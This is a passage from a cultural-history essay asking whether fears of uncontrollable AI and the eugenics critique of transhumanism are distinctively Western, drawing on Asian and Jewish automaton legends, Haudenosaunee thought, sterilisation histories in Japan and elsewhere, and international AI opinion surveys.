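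Several parts of this story resemble worries about AI. Shiva cannot withdraw what he has given, nobody has prepared a defence, and the first test nearly kills him. But Shiva did not make Vrika, whose intentions are bad from the start. The nearest modern equivalent is a terrorist who gets a recipe for a virus from a chatbot, rather than an AI that pursues its own goals.

A Chinese story about a machine involves much less danger. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist collection that reached its final form around the fourth century CE, the craftsman Yan Shi brings King Mu a mechanical performer that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king wants to execute Yan Shi, who is terrified and takes the performer apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king then tries removing its organs and finds that it cannot speak without its heart, see without its liver or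 walk without its kidneys. He asks whether human skill can match the Creator's, and takes the machine home.

*The Book of Lieh-tzu* and Giles (1912), in *Liezi, Book 5*, translate these events similarly. In a modern summary in The Living Library's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China’s AI Ambition*, the king is "angry and fearful" and orders the robot dismantled. In the translations, he is angry with the robot's maker, Yan Shi, who is the only frightened person. The summary makes a story about jealousy and admiration sound more like one about fear of robots.

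The story of Yan Shi's performer may have come from India. A note in *The Book of Lieh-tzu* mentions a very similar Buddhist tale, which reached China in translation in the third century. In the text given in *Oneself as Another*, a study of mechanical men in Buddhist literature, a craftsman passes off his machine as his son, and it ogles the queen. The king orders his servants to behead it. The craftsman weeps and begs for his son's life, then asks to do the killing himself. He pulls a wedge out of its shoulder, and it falls to pieces. The king wonders why he was angry with a pile of wood, and pays the craftsman a fortune. If the compiler of the *Liezi* adapted this tale, Galton's problem applies again, and the Chinese and Indian versions count as one piece of evidence, not two.

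Buddhist writers used mechanical men to teach that people have no permanent self. Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century commentator, pointed out that a walking wooden puppet seems to have wishes, though it is only wood and strings, and said that a person is much the same. The comparison should unsettle readers about human nature rather than about puppets. Chang Chan, who wrote a commentary on the *Liezi* in the fourth century, mentioned contemporaries who thought that human intelligence came from a mechanism. He disagreed, but the view evidently had supporters in China long before Descartes.

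In another Chinese story, an inventor does lose control of a machine. Strange History's *Ancient Chinese Automata* (2014) lists a wooden carriage with wooden horses and a wooden driver, first described in the first century CE, that ran away with the inventor's mother. The philosopher Wang Chong, who recorded the story, did not believe it and argued that such a machine would have stopped after a few days.

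### The robots that guarded the Buddha

According to legend, King Ajatasattu buried the Buddha's relics in an underground chamber, where a machine guarded them until the emperor Ashoka came for them about two centuries later. Rhys Davids (1901), in *Asoka and the Buddha-Relics*, arranged the versions by date. The underground chamber first appears in a commentary by Buddhaghosa, written some seven hundred years after Ashoka.

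In *The Legend of the Topes*, Law (1945) translates a later chronicle in which the king of the gods sends another god, Vissakamma, to protect the chamber. The description of the machine is obscure. Law has a "contrivance for killing wild beasts", while a translation that came up in a mailing-list discussion between Koch (2016) and other scholars has figures of ferocious animals, along with wooden figures whose crystal-coloured swords whirl as fast as the wind. A gold plate in the chamber bears a prediction that Ashoka will spread the relics far and wide. The machine is meant to keep everyone out until the right king arrives, and nobody loses control of it.

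The *Lokapannatti*, which ThePrint describes as an eleventh-century Buddhist text from Burma, has a more alarming version of the legend. The historian Adrienne Mayor retells it in The Conversation's *Robots guarded Buddha's relics in a legend of ancient India*. The world's robot makers live in Roma-visaya, the Greek and Roman lands, where their robots trade, farm and execute criminals. Robots hunt down and kill any maker who tries to leave. A young man from Ajatasattu's capital contrives to be reborn there, marries the chief engineer's daughter, steals the plans and sews them into his own thigh. The robots kill him, but his son takes the body to India, removes the plans and builds robots to guard the Buddha's relics. When Ashoka finds the chamber, the guards fight him until he learns how to disable them, and he ends up commanding them.

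These guards are dangerous in the same way as landmines, because they keep following their orders long after the person who gave them has died and cannot tell that the situation has changed. This is a real worry about AI systems too. But the storyteller, who already saw killer robots as Western, treats them as a prize, and the story ends happily when the right man gets hold of them.

Mayor suspects that the legend is much older than its surviving texts and may reflect gifts that Greek kings sent to Ashoka, but admits that nobody can establish its date. The underground chamber appears late in Rhys Davids's sequence, which counts against an early origin, although storytellers may have known the tale for centuries before anyone wrote it down.

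### The golem

A golem is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with sacred letters or the names of God. In the Babylonian Talmud, Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who finds that the man cannot speak and tells him to return to dust. The man poses no danger in this story, but Gershom Scholem, the leading twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, found the dangerous golem in much later stories about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, in Poland, which were circulating by the seventeenth century.

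Elijah's golem does the housework and grows larger every day. To stop it, he has to rub out the first letter of *emet* ("truth") on its forehead, leaving *met* ("dead"). In one version he can no longer reach the forehead, so he tells the golem to take off his boots. When it bends down, he erases the letter, and the falling clay crushes him. Elijah's descendant Rabbi Jacob Emden wrote in the eighteenth century that Elijah had feared the golem would destroy the world. The famous version about Rabbi Loew of Prague came later.

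Of all these stories, the golem story is closest to the fears of people in AI safety. People make a useful servant, it grows too powerful for them to control, and the whole world may suffer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, linked the golem to modern computing by titling his 1964 book on learning machines and religion *God & Golem, Inc.* It is less clear whether the golem counts as Western, because Elijah lived in Europe but belonged to a Jewish minority that European Christians often persecuted.

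### Do other cultures welcome powerful new beings?

Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) that many non-Western traditions do not treat the arrival of a powerful new being as a catastrophe. Younas accepts that AI has legitimate risks, but suggests that if other traditions have calmer ways of thinking about powerful beings, they could make our thinking about AI less anxious. Younas wants people from different cultures to create the ethics of AI together, through dialogue, instead of adapting one culture's principles for everyone else.

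Its first example is Islam, in which the Mahdi and the Dajjal, a great deceiver, both have a place in a moral journey that God guides. The Dajjal is a strange choice, because a hadith in *Sahih Muslim*, one of the two most respected Sunni collections, ranks him as the worst trial between the creation of Adam and the Last Hour. God does stay in control, and Jesus kills the Dajjal, but Christians say much the same about the Antichrist. By this standard, Christianity does not treat powerful new beings as catastrophic either, and the contrast with the West disappears.

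Younas's Confucian example is the view that power should have its place in an ethical order, and it involves no powerful new being. For Indigenous American and African peoples, Younas refers to spirits with whom humans have mutual obligations, but does not tell any particular people's story. The *Popol Vuh*, a sixteenth-century text of the K'iche' Maya of Guatemala, contains a very different story, an early and unusually clear one about tools in revolt. The gods make people out of wood, but these people have no understanding and forget their makers. The gods decide to destroy them, and the wooden people's dogs, cooking pots and grinding stones join the attack, complaining about how their owners treated them.

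The paper also points out that the dinosaurs went extinct without a "moral apocalypse". This is not very reassuring, because they were the dominant animals of their time, as humans are now.

Some Asian writers certainly imagined powerful artificial beings without expecting disaster. Yan Shi's performer and its Buddhist counterpart harm nobody, and Ashoka takes command of the relic guards. Europeans also imagined harmless creations, such as the statue that Pygmalion sculpts and marries in Ovid. But the story of Vrika alone refutes the idea that only people in the West have feared a power that its giver can't control.

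A handful of well-known stories also can't show which attitude was more common. Signe Cohen, the first scholar to study ancient Indian robot tales systematically, said at Ohio University (2018) that they are often "fragments and brief interludes" in texts about other things. In *I, Yantra*, Cohen reads them mainly as reflections on what a human being is, so they are poor evidence of what Indians thought about the dangers of machines.

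Younas adds that many cultures connect intelligence with moral maturity or spiritual insight, whereas Westerners often reduce it to reasoning speed and problem-solving. By the first standard, a machine that planned brilliantly but cared about nobody would not be intelligent. People could reasonably refuse to call it intelligent, but that would not make it any less dangerous.

The paper's second case is a database of more than 100 statements of AI ethics from governments, companies and other bodies around the world. Younas finds that they share themes such as fairness, transparency, safety and long-term responsibility, and takes this as a sign that cultures are already creating an ethics together. But Younas also says that many of the statements echo one another, so they are far from 100 independent opinions. The finding is also in tension with the first case, because if drafters in Beijing,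 Tokyo and Brussels all list safety, differences between their traditional stories may have little effect on what they want from AI.

### The seventh generation

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are a confederacy of nations whose homelands lie mostly in what is now New York State. They are famous for the principle that leaders should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation to come. Many books and websites attribute a sentence expressing this principle to the Great Law of Peace, the confederacy's oral constitution.

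The best-known English text of the Great Law is *The Constitution of the Five Nations*, which Arthur Parker, an anthropologist of Seneca descent, published in 1916. It tells chiefs to keep in view the coming generations, "even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground", but does not say how many generations. The same instructions do use the number seven, but for the thickness of a chief's skin, which should be seven spans so that criticism cannot hurt him.

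The seventh generation itself is easier to document in recent statements. In an essay published in 1980, Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, described concern for the seventh generation as one of the first mandates that chiefs receive and a guideline for decisions in council. Lyons grew up in the tradition and took part in those councils, so his essay is good evidence of what Haudenosaunee leaders believed by then. It doesn't show when they began to speak of the seventh generation. Parker's text doesn't prove that they began after 1916, since he relied largely on one man's manuscript and the Great Law had several oral versions.

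Both texts include a duty to people not yet born, however old the number is, so Western philosophers are not the only people who have cared about the distant future. But the Haudenosaunee principle is quite different from the best-known argument for longtermism.

Seven generations of 25 to 30 years come to about two centuries, whereas longtermists often think in millions of years or more. The chiefs also ask whether each decision will be good for those descendants, which doesn't require knowing how many there will be. The longtermist argument depends mostly on that number.

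The two can lead to opposite decisions, as an invented example shows. A company asks a council for permission to dig a mine that will poison a river in 150 years and ruin the lives of 10,000 people. It promises to spend the profits on research that will lower the chance of human extinction by one part in a trillion. If the future could hold 10^58 people, as in Bostrom's estimate, that reduction is worth 10^46 lives, and anyone who decides only by multiplying probabilities by lives should approve the mine. A council that follows Lyons's guideline should refuse, because the mine would harm the seventh generation.

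They also disagree about people who might never exist. The faces beneath the ground belong to descendants who will be born, and the chiefs owe them a good place to live. Neither text requires the chiefs to make their descendants as numerous as possible, let alone to fill other galaxies with them. Some longtermists count it as a great loss if those extra people never live, but others don't, and their views are much closer to the Haudenosaunee one.

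Looking two centuries ahead may be enough to take in the danger from AI. Most people who warn about extinction from AI expect the danger within decades, and if they are right, there will be no seventh generation. A Haudenosaunee chief could take the warning seriously without accepting any calculation about the far future.

### Can a mind become so perfect that it ends humanity?

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Moynihan accepts that many cultures expect an apocalypse. He argues that what is more specifically Christian in AI futurism is the combination of beliefs that history is the perfecting of mind or spirit, that this perfection is inevitable or near, and that reaching it may endanger everything human. His main example is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who thought evolution was carrying intelligence beyond the flesh. Teilhard wrote that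 its triumph would demand the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

Moynihan suggests that this began with an accident of language. The Greek *teleios*, "perfect", is related to *telos*, "end", and to a word meaning "to die". The Neoplatonists, late ancient followers of Plato, taught that a mind becomes perfect by losing everything that separates it from an original unity. Abrahamic theologians then applied this pattern to all of history. Some Christians, such as Gregory of Nyssa in the fourth century, warned against reaching perfection too quickly, while some medieval mystics looked forward to it. Moynihan sees the same split today between people in AI safety and accelerationists.

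Moynihan's own examples show that the connection between perfection and extinction is not specifically Christian. The Sanskrit *nirvana* and the Pali *parinibbuto* both suggest a flame going out, and the Arabic *fana'* is the Sufi word for the annihilation of the self in God. He lists all three languages as Indo-European, but Arabic is Semitic, so the connection is more widespread than he says.

But these examples don't refute his narrower claim, because none of them is about history. A Buddhist reaches nirvana as an individual, and a Sufi can experience *fana'* and return to teach others. Neither expects humanity as a whole to vanish when history reaches its goal. "Christian" may still be too narrow a label, and Moynihan sometimes writes "Abrahamic" instead.

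A better challenge comes from China. In the second century CE, the Confucian scholar He Xiu described three ages that rise from disorder to great peace, about a thousand years before Joachim of Fiore described his own three. The reformer Kang Youwei (1858–1927) turned He's ages into a theory of world progress. Kang thought that after an age of perfect equality, people would take up Daoist immortality, then Buddhahood, and finally leave the human world behind. He knew something of Western science and history from translations, so he is not an independent case. But his three ages came from a commentary on a Confucian classic, and his last stages came from Daoism and Buddhism.

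Moynihan also compares superintelligence to God's omnipotence. Some medieval theologians imagined a God who could do anything to matter or minds and was not bound by any human idea of goodness. This God is quite like Bostrom's imaginary AI, which turns the world into paperclips because that is its only goal. Moynihan traces the idea from the Ash'arites, a school of Islamic theology that began in tenth-century Iraq, to the English Franciscan William of Ockham. If he is right, one of the features of AI futurism that seems most Christian began in Islamic theology.

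Some accelerationists believe that mind is destined to outgrow humanity, but that belief is a poor description of much of AI safety, because a person can fear superintelligence while thinking that it is neither inevitable nor the goal of history. Moynihan himself thinks the risks are real and says he does not want to undermine work on AI safety.

Moynihan also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction, which many critics treat as the same idea. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by bringing justice to the wicked and the innocent and showing that suffering had a purpose. Extinction ends that order, because the only beings we know of who care about right and wrong disappear while the universe continues. He writes that extinction "heralds only the ending of sense", and he considers it a modern idea.

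None of the five religious last ages is an extinction in this sense. Even the week of swords in the Buddhist discourse leaves survivors, who learn from it. Thelot describes the AI catastrophe as a necessary step towards paradise, but people who expect an uncontrolled AI to kill everyone think the story ends at Thelot's fourth stage, with no paradise afterwards.

Other AI futurists keep part of the apocalyptic story. They think AI will bring either ruin or a permanent utopia, after a moment of decision that closely resembles a last judgement. Moynihan is especially suspicious of the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence will settle all of history's questions. Following Hans Blumenberg, he sees this as an attempt to keep promises that religion made but could not fulfil. He would rather make the world "survivable rather than solved", because people need to be able to correct their values.

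The distinction also shows that the idea of existential risk depends on assuming that humanity's losses would be permanent. A Hindu or Buddhist who takes the traditional cycles literally may deny this. If worlds end and form again without limit, and beings keep being reborn in them, no disaster on Earth can destroy the future for good. Someone who believes this still has every reason to prevent the deaths of eight billion people, but not the additional reason that longtermists give. Many people in cultures where time runs only once also reject the assumption, even though it seems to belong to those cultures. A Christian or Muslim who is certain that God will raise the dead cannot believe that an AI could end humanity's prospects for ever.

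## Is the eugenics objection only about the West?

People in many places, not just in the West, have hoped to escape death or feared losing control of something powerful. Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities by influencing who has children, looks more distinctively Western. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism, and through it the drive to build AGI, descends from the eugenics movement that Galton's followers built in Britain and the United States.

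### From Huxley to AGI

In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two critics, Gebru calls the link "direct" and says this came as a surprise. Torres's history runs roughly like this:

1. The first eugenicists tried to change the population over many generations, by getting people with "desirable" traits to have more children and other people to have fewer.
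2. Some of them asked why they should stop at perfecting humanity when they could create a superior species. This was the beginning of transhumanism.
3. From the 1970s, genetic engineering promised much faster changes, which parents could choose for themselves.
4. The transhumanist movement that formed in the late 1980s joined the old goal to the new methods.
5. Some of its members set out to build AGI, which they expected to produce posthumans.

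Julian Huxley is the best evidence for the second step. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, shows that Huxley sketched a "new religion for the future" in February 1951 and called it transhumanism, six years before his famous essay. According to Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, while he was still promoting transhumanism. The theologian Oliver Dürr reports that at a London symposium in 1962, Huxley called modern civilisation "dysgenic", meaning that it was making the population genetically worse, and asked for new techniques of reproduction. Huxley suggested, for example, that couples use sperm from selected donors to have children.

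Huxley plainly saw eugenics and transhumanism as parts of one project. It is less clear how much coercion he would have accepted. In the 1920s he dismissed talk of "eugenic policemen" as a travesty, but in a 1936 lecture to the Eugenics Society he considered making long-term unemployment a ground for sterilisation.

Huxley's influence on today's transhumanists is less certain. Max More says he coined "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1990, and Natasha Vita-More, another leading transhumanist, calls the supposed connection with Huxley a misconception. Dunér disagrees. Huxley and More both wanted humanity to take charge of its own evolution, which they thought was speeding up. Huxley called the evolution of mind "anti-entropic", and More named his philosophy after "extropy", his term for the opposite of entropy. These similarities are fairly specific, but Dunér warns that similarity does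 not prove influence, and both men had read Nietzsche. She also thinks the wider trends would probably have taken the same course even if Huxley had never coined the word.

The last step is the weakest. Gebru's main evidence is Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI and wants to create posthumans. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him, so Goertzel has a documented personal link to at least one major company. But people evidently wanted to build thinking machines independently of transhumanism. In 1950, before Huxley's sketch, Alan Turing published his paper on whether machines can think, and in 1955 John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed their research on "artificial intelligence".

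The links also reach some of the seven TESCREAL views much better than others.

| | Link to eugenics | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Huxley promoted both | Documented for Huxley, inferred for most later transhumanists |
| Extropianism | More's ideas resemble Huxley's | The resemblance is documented, the influence inferred |
| Singularitarianism | Many of its supporters were transhumanists | Shared membership is documented, descent inferred |
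| Cosmism | Goertzel wants to create posthumans | His aim is documented, but the movement's name is Russian |
| Rationalism | Yudkowsky had been an Extropian | Documented for him, inferred for the community |
| Effective Altruism | Shared offices, donors and members with longtermists | Descent is inferred, and concern about famine is a separate source |
| Longtermism | Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms | Documented for Bostrom, inferred for longtermists who don't want posthumans |

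Gebru concedes part of this in the conversation, saying that the last three views need not be transhumanist, and suggests that all seven instead share the aim of maximising some kind of utility. Torres replies that utilitarianism has been hugely influential among them, but that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian. So neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism is a belief that everyone in the bundle must hold.

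### The same attitudes?

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old eugenicists' prejudices survive in the new movements. Torres's strongest evidence is a 1996 email in which Bostrom wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and used a racial slur. Bostrom repudiated the email in 2023 but left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres also objects that Peter Singer defended infanticide for some disabled babies.

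Another piece of evidence, a passage Dürr quotes from Bostrom, is weaker than it looks. In it, Bostrom worries that people with less intellectual achievement are having more children, so that we might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". He did list this among the existential risks in 2002, but he went on to say that IQ scores had been rising and that natural evolution is so slow that other developments will make the question irrelevant.

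The email and the other remarks deserve criticism whatever their origin, but they are poor evidence of intellectual descent from Galton. Torres's own Truthdig article, *A Short History of Eugenics*, finds the same contempt for the weak in Plato and Aristotle, and in Seneca, who wrote approvingly of drowning deformed children. It describes such practices as common throughout history. If contempt for disabled people is that common, finding it in Oxford doesn't show that it came from Galton.

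### Japan

Leaving geography aside, the critics' moral complaint is roughly that it is wrong to rank people by their inherited qualities and then arrange for fewer of the low-ranked to be born. Japan's Eugenic Protection Act, which parliament passed in 1948, did this openly. The purpose stated in its first article was to "prevent the birth of inferior descendants".

Doctors could sterilise patients with certain conditions if the patients and their spouses consented. They could also apply to a local board for permission to operate without consent. In 1953 the health ministry told prefectural governors that physical restraint, anaesthetics and deception might be acceptable where truly unavoidable. In 1954 and 1957 it complained that the prefectures were performing too few operations and asked them to meet their targets.

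A ruling of 3 July 2024 in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2024) describes how doctors sterilised disabled people. One couple who sued were both deaf. In 1960, the day after the wife was found to be pregnant, her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors aborted the pregnancy and sterilised her. They counted the mother's consent as the couple's. Another plaintiff, who has cerebral palsy, was 12 or 13 when doctors sterilised her.

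Japan sterilised about 25,000 people under eugenic provisions that its parliament removed in 1996. California, which critics of transhumanism mention much more often, sterilised about 20,000 and repealed its law in 1979.

FLAC, an Irish legal charity, reports that 16,500 of the Japanese operations were non-consensual, a figure Torres also uses. ABC News, in *Japan's top court orders government to compensate disabled people*, adds that more than 8,000 other people consented, probably under pressure. The Supreme Court of Japan refused to treat this second group as volunteers. It held that merely asking someone to give up having children for eugenic reasons offends their dignity, and noted that the law contained nothing to ensure that consent was free.

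The judges also held that the law's purpose was unjustifiable even in the social conditions of 1948, because the law assumed that people with certain disabilities were inferior. The critics make the same objection to ranking people, and it contains no reference to the West.

In October 2024, Japan's House of Representatives unanimously apologised for "erroneous policies based on eugenics" (The Japan Times, 2024). Under a law that took effect in January 2025, victims can claim 15 million yen, their spouses 5 million, and people who had abortions without consent 2 million (The Japan Times, 2025). Jiji Press' *Takaichi Meets with Forced Sterilization Victims* (2026) reports about 59,000 abortions, but says officials had certified only 1,560 cases of all kinds by the end of November 2025. A lawyer for the victims thought some had not heard of the law and others were still afraid to speak.

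### China, Singapore and Latin America

In 1993 China's government published a draft law whose title, in English, included the word "eugenics". After protests abroad it changed the title, and in 1994 the legislature passed the Law on Maternal and Infant Health Care. Under this law, which took effect in June 1995, couples had to have a medical examination before marrying. If a doctor found a serious genetic disease that made children inadvisable, the couple could marry only if they agreed to long-term contraception or sterilisation. No reliable count exists of how many couples this affected. Gansu province had gone further in 1988, when it banned people with intellectual disabilities from having children, and it reportedly sterilised more than 5,000 of them within a few years. China made the premarital examinations voluntary in 2003.

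Singapore's government used rewards to influence who had children. In August 1983 the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, warned that educated women were having too few children and uneducated women too many. The Graduate Mothers' Scheme of 1984 gave priority in primary school admission to children whose mothers had a degree and at least three children. Later that year the government offered poor women with little schooling 10,000 Singapore dollars to be sterilised after one or two children. Many graduates disliked the school scheme as well. The ruling party's share of the vote fell by almost 13 percentage points that December, and the government dropped the school scheme in 1985, before many families could use it.

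In Latin America, Renato Kehl founded a eugenics society in São Paulo in 1918. The historian Nancy Leys Stepan has shown that most of the region's eugenicists followed the French in believing that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. On that theory, clean water and treatment for syphilis count as eugenics, so much of the eugenicists' work was ordinary public health. The Mexican state of Veracruz passed a sterilisation law in 1932, but historians have found little evidence that doctors used it. The Catholic Church, which condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, was one of the main obstacles to it elsewhere.

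Peru is a harder case. Between 1996 and 2000 its health ministry sterilised more than 270,000 women, many of them poor and Indigenous, and often without proper consent. The government called this family planning and said nothing about improving heredity. The objection to coercion applies in full, but the objection to ranking applies only if officials thought these women's children were worth less than other people's. That is plausible but takes more evidence to prove.

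### Did they borrow it from the West?

Eugenic ideas in East Asia came largely from the West. Galton's books reached Japan, and Otsubo (2005) describes eugenics there as a "biological" part of the effort to compete with Western nations. *Eugenics in Japan* explains that most Japanese eugenicists learned by reading and few knew foreign eugenicists personally. Japanese eugenicists condemned the American eugenicist Charles Davenport for trying to keep Japanese immigrants out of the United States, but cited him as an authority at home. *Intermarriage and Motherhood* (2022) describes how eugenic ideas reached colonial Korea partly through Japan, and how the aims of Korean nationalists overlapped with those of their colonial rulers.

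China's best-known eugenicist, Pan Guangdan, studied in the United States in the 1920s. Lee Kuan Yew cited a study of twins in Minnesota to support his own argument.

These are therefore not five independent inventions, and counting them as separate proofs that eugenics is a universal human idea would ignore Galton's problem. But calling their source "Anglo-American" is too narrow, since Brazilians took their theory of heredity largely from France, and the same theory was popular among Japanese eugenicists. *Forced Sterilizations in Japan* traces the country's first sterilisation law, from 1940, to the example of Nazi Germany. Doctors carried out only a few hundred operations under that law, partly because families did not want their lines to end. The far larger programme began in 1948, when Japanese legislators were worried about feeding a crowded country after the war.

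Borrowing the idea of eugenics does not excuse the Japanese who acted on it, either. Japanese officials set the sterilization targets, and Japanese doctors held the patients down. The judges in Tokyo did not treat the idea's English origin as a reason to reduce the compensation.

### When nobody is forced

Most transhumanists reject the coercive practices in these histories. Bostrom has written that governments should not impose a single solution, and that individuals should consult their own consciences when making decisions for themselves and their families. If coercion was the only thing wrong with eugenics, this position answers the objection.

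The critics think it wasn't. Dürr argues that a choice can be legally free while employers, schools and neighbours make it very hard to refuse. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, points out that the word "enhancement" implies that some traits are better than others, and argues that transhumanists appeal to individual choice to avoid saying which. The old eugenicists also trusted voluntary methods. In 1925 the Mexican philosopher José Vasconcelos, who opposed Anglo-Saxon racism and celebrated racial mixture, predicted that uglier stocks would give way to more handsome ones "by voluntary extinction", and he included Black people among those who would disappear.

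From the 1980s, many South Korean parents used ultrasound to learn a fetus's sex and aborted girls. No official told them to, and in 1987 the government banned doctors from disclosing the sex. By 1990, about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal ratio of about 105. Thousands of parents, choosing privately, had reproduced an old ranking of sons above daughters. The ratio returned to normal by about 2007, as parents came to value daughters more.

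Defenders of voluntary enhancement can accept this example and still reply that ranking traits is different from ranking people. A mother who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida doesn't think that people with spina bifida matter less. Defenders can add that banning a choice is also coercive, and that a government that decides which embryos parents may choose is closer to the old eugenics than the parents are. I think the distinction between traits and people is sound, but millions of parents' choices could still combine to do harm. If nearly all parents avoid having deaf children, those who are still born deaf may find fewer teachers who can sign, even though no parent wished them harm.

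| | Pressure from the state | Ranking by inherited worth |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1948–96 | Force | Yes, in the law's own words |
| China's 1994 law | Refusal of permission to marry | Yes in effect, though the law speaks of disease |
| Singapore, 1984–85 | Money and school places | Yes, using the mother's education as a sign of it |
| Sex selection in South Korea | None, and the state opposed it | Yes, of boys over girls |
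| Parents who choose an embryo without a fatal disease | None | Disputed |
| An adult who takes a drug to improve memory | None | No |

There is little good evidence on how views of embryo selection differ between countries. The closest large study, a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, asked about changing a baby's genes instead. In the median country, 14 per cent thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent. India was the only place where a majority agreed, at 64 per cent. The question did not mention choosing between embryos, and people may decide differently when they are paying a clinic. But the result does not fit well with the idea that wanting to design more intelligent babies is a Western preference.

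### What the wider history changes

The objection to eugenics does not depend on calling it "Western", and is stronger without that label. Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics* mentions the Japanese law in a single sentence, then concludes that eugenics has haunted the world "across Western history". This could lead readers to think that only the West was at fault, although a woman sterilised in Hiroshima has the same complaint as one sterilised in Sacramento.

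The wider history doesn't refute Gebru and Torres's claim about descent, since Huxley took part in both movements regardless of what happened in Singapore. But descent alone can't justify the moral objection, because too many harmless practices share that ancestry, including counselling couples about cystic fibrosis. Dunér cites research showing that most of the pioneers of human genetics were active eugenicists. Genetic counselling, named in 1947, developed in the same circles, yet by the end of the 1950s counsellors generally held that they should serve the individual patient rather than the population.

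Japanese judges struck down the country's eugenics law under an article of the constitution that requires respect for people as individuals. American officials had drafted most of that constitution in 1946. The law and the principle the judges used against it both had Western origins, so a Western origin cannot be what made the law wrong.

Knowing the eugenic ancestry does give critics good reason to check whether a new project ranks people by IQ or relies on consent that people could not easily have refused to give. Some AI futurists would fail such a check. An engineer who would be content for machines to replace humanity because the machines will be cleverer is ranking lives by intelligence and accepting the disappearance of the lower-ranked, whether the engineer works in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Someone who wants to stop those machines from being built, so that people of every level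 of ability can go on living, rejects that ranking.

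## Do people outside the West share the hopes and fears about AI?

In an essay for Asia Times, the journalist Jan Krikke contrasts Western fear of superintelligence with Chinese calm. Krikke attributes the fear to "Promethean guilt", the sense that unrestrained innovation invites disaster, and the calm to both Chinese traditions that treat intelligence as part of nature and confidence that institutions can steer AI. The essay gives no data on public opinion in either place, but we can test its claim. If fear of advanced AI is distinctively Western, people elsewhere should express much less of it when asked the same question.

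Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. A nurse in Nairobi might worry that AI will take her job, that it will spread lies, or that nobody will be able to switch it off. A pollster could record her as "concerned about AI" in all three cases, but critics call only the last worry Western.

### Hope and worry in general

The broadest surveys give Krikke some support. In 34 of 37 countries, Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most hopeful, ahead of people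 in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) has the best sample, covering 25 countries. Between January and April 2025, interviewers surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, nearly all by phone or face to face, and Pew surveyed Americans separately through a standing panel. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 34 per cent were mainly concerned, 16 per cent mainly excited, and 42 per cent equally both.

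Americans and Italians were the most concerned, at 50 per cent, and South Koreans the least, at 16 per cent. But Brazilians, at 48 per cent, were about as concerned as Australians and Greeks.

A third survey gives a different ranking. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 countries and territories, conducted in July and August 2025. Respondents rated the seriousness of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", on a four-point scale from very serious to not at all serious. GlobeScan published the answers of Gen Z, roughly people born since the late 1990s. In this group, 40 per cent of Americans but only 13 per cent of Chinese called the dangers very serious, which supports Krikke's contrast between the two superpowers. But the share was also 40 per cent among young Indians and 13 per cent among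 young Italians.

If we count Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia as Western, the average is 24 per cent across the 12 Western countries and 26 per cent across the other 21. If we also count the five Latin American countries as Western, both averages are about 25.5 per cent. Neither comparison suggests that the West is more worried, though both give Singapore as much weight as India, and neighbouring countries are not independent cases.

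The two surveys also disagree about particular countries.

| | Pew Research Center: adults more concerned than excited | GlobeScan: Gen Z who call AI's dangers "very serious" |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 13% |
| Australia | 49% | 34% |
| Brazil | 48% | 23% |
| India | 19% | 40% |
| South Korea | 16% | 21% |

Someone could cite the first column to argue that Indians are calm about AI, or the second to argue that they are alarmed.

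Part of the difference arises because the surveys reached different people. Pew interviewed Indians in person and so reached many who rarely go online, while GlobeScan's young Indians were all internet users. Only 14 per cent of Pew's Indian respondents had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan and Germany, and it is hard to be concerned about something one has barely heard of. Attitudes in India may also have been changing quickly. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) shows that nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2.

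Asking people whether AI is dangerous is also different from asking whether they expect to benefit from it. A student in Delhi can think AI is dangerous and still expect to gain more from it than she loses. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common and that the same people often feel both. Essays that describe one civilisation as hopeful and another as afraid tend to overlook people who feel both.

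Worry about jobs follows yet another pattern. Ipsos surveyed 23,642 online adults in 30 countries for its *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), and 67 per cent expected AI to destroy many jobs in their country. The figure was highest in Indonesia and Singapore, at 76 per cent, and lowest in Japan, at 46 per cent. These results are almost no evidence of whether people fear that AI will escape human control, because AI can put people out of work while remaining under control.

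### Losing control of AI

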